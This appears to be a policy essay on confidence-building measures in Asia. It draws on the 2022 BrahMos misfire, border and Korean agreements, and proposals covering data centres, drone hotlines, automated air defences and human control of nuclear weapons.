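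According to a reconstruction in the Federation of American Scientists' *Flying Under The Radar* (2022), Pakistani radar detected the missile at 6:43 p.m., and it crossed the border three minutes later and crashed near the town of Mian Channu at 6:50. It was unarmed and injured nobody. According to Pakistani officials, India did not use its military hotline to warn them, and it took two days to issue a public statement. Pakistan stopped all flights for nearly six hours and reportedly kept front-line bases on high alert until 14 March. USIP, an American peace institute, cites later reports that Pakistan prepared a retaliatory strike but held back.

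India investigated alone, although Pakistan wanted a joint inquiry, and dismissed three officers that August. CASS, a Pakistani air-power institute, argues that India's silence violated another 1991 agreement, on airspace violations. *Under The Shadow Of BrahMos*, by Bukhari and Javed, quotes the relevant article, which requires a prompt investigation of any accidental violation and requires that the other air force be told the results "without delay, through diplomatic channels". India's conduct fits badly with that wording, but the article sets no deadline for a first warning and doesn't mention the hotline. The Lahore promise covers only accidents that risk fallout or nuclear war, and India could argue that an unarmed conventional missile posed neither risk.

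The two governments have not closed this gap. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* (2024) gives two reasons. India regards the accident as a single mistake that it has already corrected. It also presents BrahMos as a purely conventional weapon, and including cruise missiles in an agreement designed for nuclear missiles would blur that distinction. Governments may similarly object to AI agreements if accepting limits on a surveillance program would imply that the program helps to find nuclear launchers.

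The hotline has a mixed record. The two directors of military operations used it to renew a ceasefire in February 2021 and to end the fighting in May 2025. Mansoor and Ullah write that the hotlines tend to be inactive during crises because the two countries have no agreed procedures for de-escalation. This fits 2022 but not 2025. *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia* argues that a fast Indian missile would reach Pakistan in two to five minutes, too soon for a call. But the call India failed to make in 2022 would still have been useful after the crash, while Pakistan was deciding how to respond.

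### The Himalayan and Korean agreements

India and China signed their main border agreements between 1993 and 2013. The first commits them to keep few troops near the Line of Actual Control and to pull back soldiers who stray across it. The second, from 1996, bans shooting and explosives within two kilometres of the line and keeps combat aircraft ten kilometres away. A 2005 protocol requires patrols that meet to stop where they are and then return to base, and the 2013 agreement forbids soldiers to follow the other side's patrols in disputed areas. The 1996 agreement, by its own terms, can't be fully implemented until the two governments agree on where the line runs, and they still don't.

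The rule against shooting held at Galwan in 2020, but the agreements failed in their larger purpose. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said the Indian soldiers carried guns but followed long-standing practice and did not fire them. Afterwards India reportedly gave commanders more freedom to use firearms. That September each side accused the other of firing warning shots, the first reported gunfire on the border in 45 years.

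The two Koreas went further in September 2018. They banned artillery drills near the land border, removed some guard posts and created no-fly zones, which kept drones 10 to 15 kilometres from the dividing line. They also agreed that each side would give a series of warnings before opening fire. North Korea later broke the agreement repeatedly, including in December 2022, when it sent five drones into the South. When the North launched a spy satellite in November 2023, South Korea responded by suspending the no-fly zones so that its drones could watch the border again. The North renounced the whole agreement the next day, and the South suspended the rest in June 2024. South Korean President Lee Jae Myung said in August 2025 that he wanted to restore the agreement step by step.

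South Korea's first step was to drop the limits on surveillance, because it feared a surprise attack. A ban on AI surveillance would probably face the same pressure in any crisis. The 1988 pledge has been easier to keep because it does not take away anything either army uses every day.

### Why Israel and Iran have nothing similar

Israel and Iran have had no diplomatic relations since 1979, so they have no embassies through which to exchange lists. They share no border, so they have no border patrols to separate. Third countries could carry messages between them, but the two governments also have incompatible goals.

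India and Pakistan each wanted to protect their own nuclear sites and feared retaliation if they attacked the other's. Israel has long tried to destroy its enemies' nuclear programmes. It attacked Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, a Syrian reactor in 2007 and Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. A pledge like the one India and Pakistan signed in 1988 would protect the sites in Iran that Israel most wants to hit.

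Israel and Iran have no relations, but they might one day accept a narrower deal, such as a written understanding not to attack hospitals or water plants. Israel and Hezbollah, which also had no relations, accepted a written understanding in 1996 not to attack civilians. The United States and France helped negotiate it, and a monitoring group heard complaints. It did not end the fighting, but it gave both sides a way to complain about violations without immediately escalating.

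### A list of data centres

An agreement between India and Pakistan on data centres could copy most of the text of their 1988 agreement on nuclear sites. Each government would promise not to damage listed data centres in the other country or help anyone else to do so, and they would exchange lists every 1 January. This example is hypothetical, and such an agreement would face several problems that the nuclear one does not.

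The most serious obstacle to extending the 1988 pledge to data centres is military use. The pledge protects military reactors and enrichment plants, but destroying one would have little effect on a battle that week. A data centre might be running the software that chooses the next day's targets. If the pledge covered every listed building regardless of use, an army could shield its targeting software by running it on a bank's servers. Limiting the pledge to civilian buildings would allow an attacker to claim that any site had military users, and such claims are already hard to settle under the law of war.

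A compromise would let each government list only sites that it declares free of military work, and require it to remove a site from the list 90 days before such work begins there. Nobody could check the declaration without inspecting customers' data, and software can move between buildings in minutes. But an attack would be much easier to detect than secret military work, because physical damage to a data centre is hard to hide. The promise not to attack listed sites could therefore work better than the promise not to use them for military work.

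Foreign ownership complicates the list further. India could include Google's planned site at Visakhapatnam, since the 1988 wording covers installations "in the other country" regardless of who owns them. But Google would know far more than the Indian government about who was using the servers, and might not want to tell either government. The same wording would leave out Pakistani data stored in Dubai or Singapore. The agreement would not bind China or the United States, although India and Pakistan would have promised not to encourage an attack by anyone else.

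Secrecy would be less of a problem for commercial sites, because companies advertise their locations and satellites can see the power lines and cooling equipment that large data centres need. Governments would leave secret military sites off the list, as the 1988 agreement lets them do in practice. But the lists would have to give exact positions, because the vague coordinates used under the 1988 agreement would not work in a city. A circle of 113 square kilometres would cover nearly a fifth of Mumbai, and one in Rawalpindi could include the Nur Khan air base.

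The two governments would also have to decide what counts as damage. In the Gulf, a drone that came down near a data centre caused an outage. The 1988 ban applies to actions "aimed at" an installation, so a strike on a nearby power station might be allowed even if it shut the servers down. The new agreement could list each site's own substation and cooling plant, but not the whole national grid.

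Hacking is harder to cover in an agreement. Mehmood proposes a separate ban on disruptive cyberattacks against nuclear sites, which might still permit spying. The line between disruption and spying would be very hard to draw for data centres, because a hacker who has broken in to read files can often delete them too.

Pakistan may have little reason to sign an agreement protecting data centres. India proposed extending the 1988 pledge to cities and economic targets in 1994 and again in 1998. Pakistan refused both times, partly because its deterrent depends on being able to threaten such places. In 1994 it replied that India should also move troops and long-range weapons away from major cities, and India did not agree. Data centres are economic targets, and India has far more of them to lose. Pakistan's interest would grow if it built the AI data centres for which its government set aside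 electricity in May 2025.

There is a precedent for sparing civilian infrastructure without a formal agreement. CLAWS's *Military Confidence Building Measures between India and Pakistan* (2025) says India and Pakistan both refrained from bombing population centres, dams and irrigation works in the 1971 war. But India attacked the oil tanks at Karachi, so the restraint did not cover everything of economic value.

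A short list of purely civilian sites, such as those holding hospital or banking records, therefore looks more realistic than a general ban. It would protect ordinary people from some of the disruption that followed the attacks in the Gulf, but it would not cover the computers that either army uses for AI. Akhtar and Neog warn that widening the 1988 agreement could endanger what already works, so the two governments should put data centres in a separate document.

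### Drone hotlines and slower air defence

APLN proposes a special channel for drone incidents, so that officers can quickly explain what crossed the border and why. India and China have already handled one incident in roughly this way. In December 2017, an Indian drone lost contact with its operators and crashed on the Chinese side of the border near Sikkim. India said its border troops immediately alerted the Chinese, who gave them the drone's location. China still protested, but the incident did not escalate.

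South Asian Voices proposes that India and Pakistan upgrade their military hotline to a secure, round-the-clock link to both air forces' operations rooms. If either side suspected jamming or false signals, both would share raw recordings of radio activity within 12 hours. The link is sensible, but sharing recordings would be much harder to agree on because they reveal how a country's radars and jammers work. The Indian Army has already trained software on such data, so Pakistan is unlikely to supply more.

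A short message would be easier to agree on. Within an hour, an officer could say that a drone belonged to his side, that it was unarmed and that its crew had lost control. This would help with accidents but not with deliberate attacks, because a government can also lie over a hotline. Pakistan publicly denied its first drone attack in May 2025, and a private denial would probably have been no more convincing to India.

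Another APLN proposal is a "pause-and-verify" rule for automated air defences. When a warning is ambiguous, the crew would need a second source of confirmation before attacking more kinds of target. For example, a battery could keep firing at drones coming towards it, but would need a report from another radar or a senior officer before firing at an aircraft across the border.

The danger of waiting depends on the target's speed. In 30 seconds a BrahMos flies about 25 kilometres, while a drone at 180 kilometres an hour covers only 1.5. The rule could therefore require more checks for slow objects than for fast ones. Each country could adopt it alone, and would benefit even if its rival did not, because it would be less likely to shoot down its own aircraft. Neither India nor Pakistan could ever be sure that the other was following the rule, but because neither would need to be, it is the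 easiest of these measures to start with.

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Pakistan and India disagree about how to regulate autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human input. In 2013 Pakistan became the first state to call for a ban. It still wants legally binding limits and meaningful human control. India prefers voluntary norms under the existing law of war. In December 2023 Pakistan voted for a General Assembly resolution that asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views on these weapons, and India was one of four countries that voted against it.

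Both positions suit the governments that hold them. A binding treaty would restrict India more than Pakistan, because India has more money to spend on such weapons and does not want to limit its options against China. But it would also restrict Pakistan, which is developing its own military AI. India has instead written rules for its own forces. In October 2024 it launched a framework for testing whether military AI is trustworthy, according to The News International.

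South Korea has been the most active regional state in promoting voluntary rules. It hosted a summit on military AI in Seoul in September 2024, where about 60 countries, including Pakistan but not India or China, endorsed a "Blueprint for Action". Support had weakened by the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, where only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the final document. South Korea endorsed it, but the United States and China did not.

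### Human control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the best-known promise the United States and China have made on this subject. Neither government can inspect the other's command system to check that humans do keep control, and the statement does not cover AI that interprets warnings or advises the people who decide.

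APLN suggests that India and Pakistan make a similar declaration. Neither has shown any wish to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so they would give up very little. Pakistan and South Korea have already endorsed the principle through the Seoul blueprint, which contains similar language on nuclear weapons. But the blueprint is not binding, and as of early December 2026 no pair of regional rivals is known to have made a joint pledge.

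South Asian Voices goes further and proposes that a neutral third party verify human control, but it does not explain how. Inspectors would presumably need access to nuclear command software and procedures, which are among each country's most closely guarded secrets. A declaration without verification is more likely. Its main benefit would be in a crisis, when it might slightly reduce each side's fear that the other had automated its response.

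Other regional states would find even a declaration difficult. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep humans in control of them. North Korea could make the promise without changing its law on automatic retaliation, if that law means only that an officer would give the order in Kim's place. The promise would do little to reassure South Korea, because it mainly fears that a frightened officer would launch by mistake.
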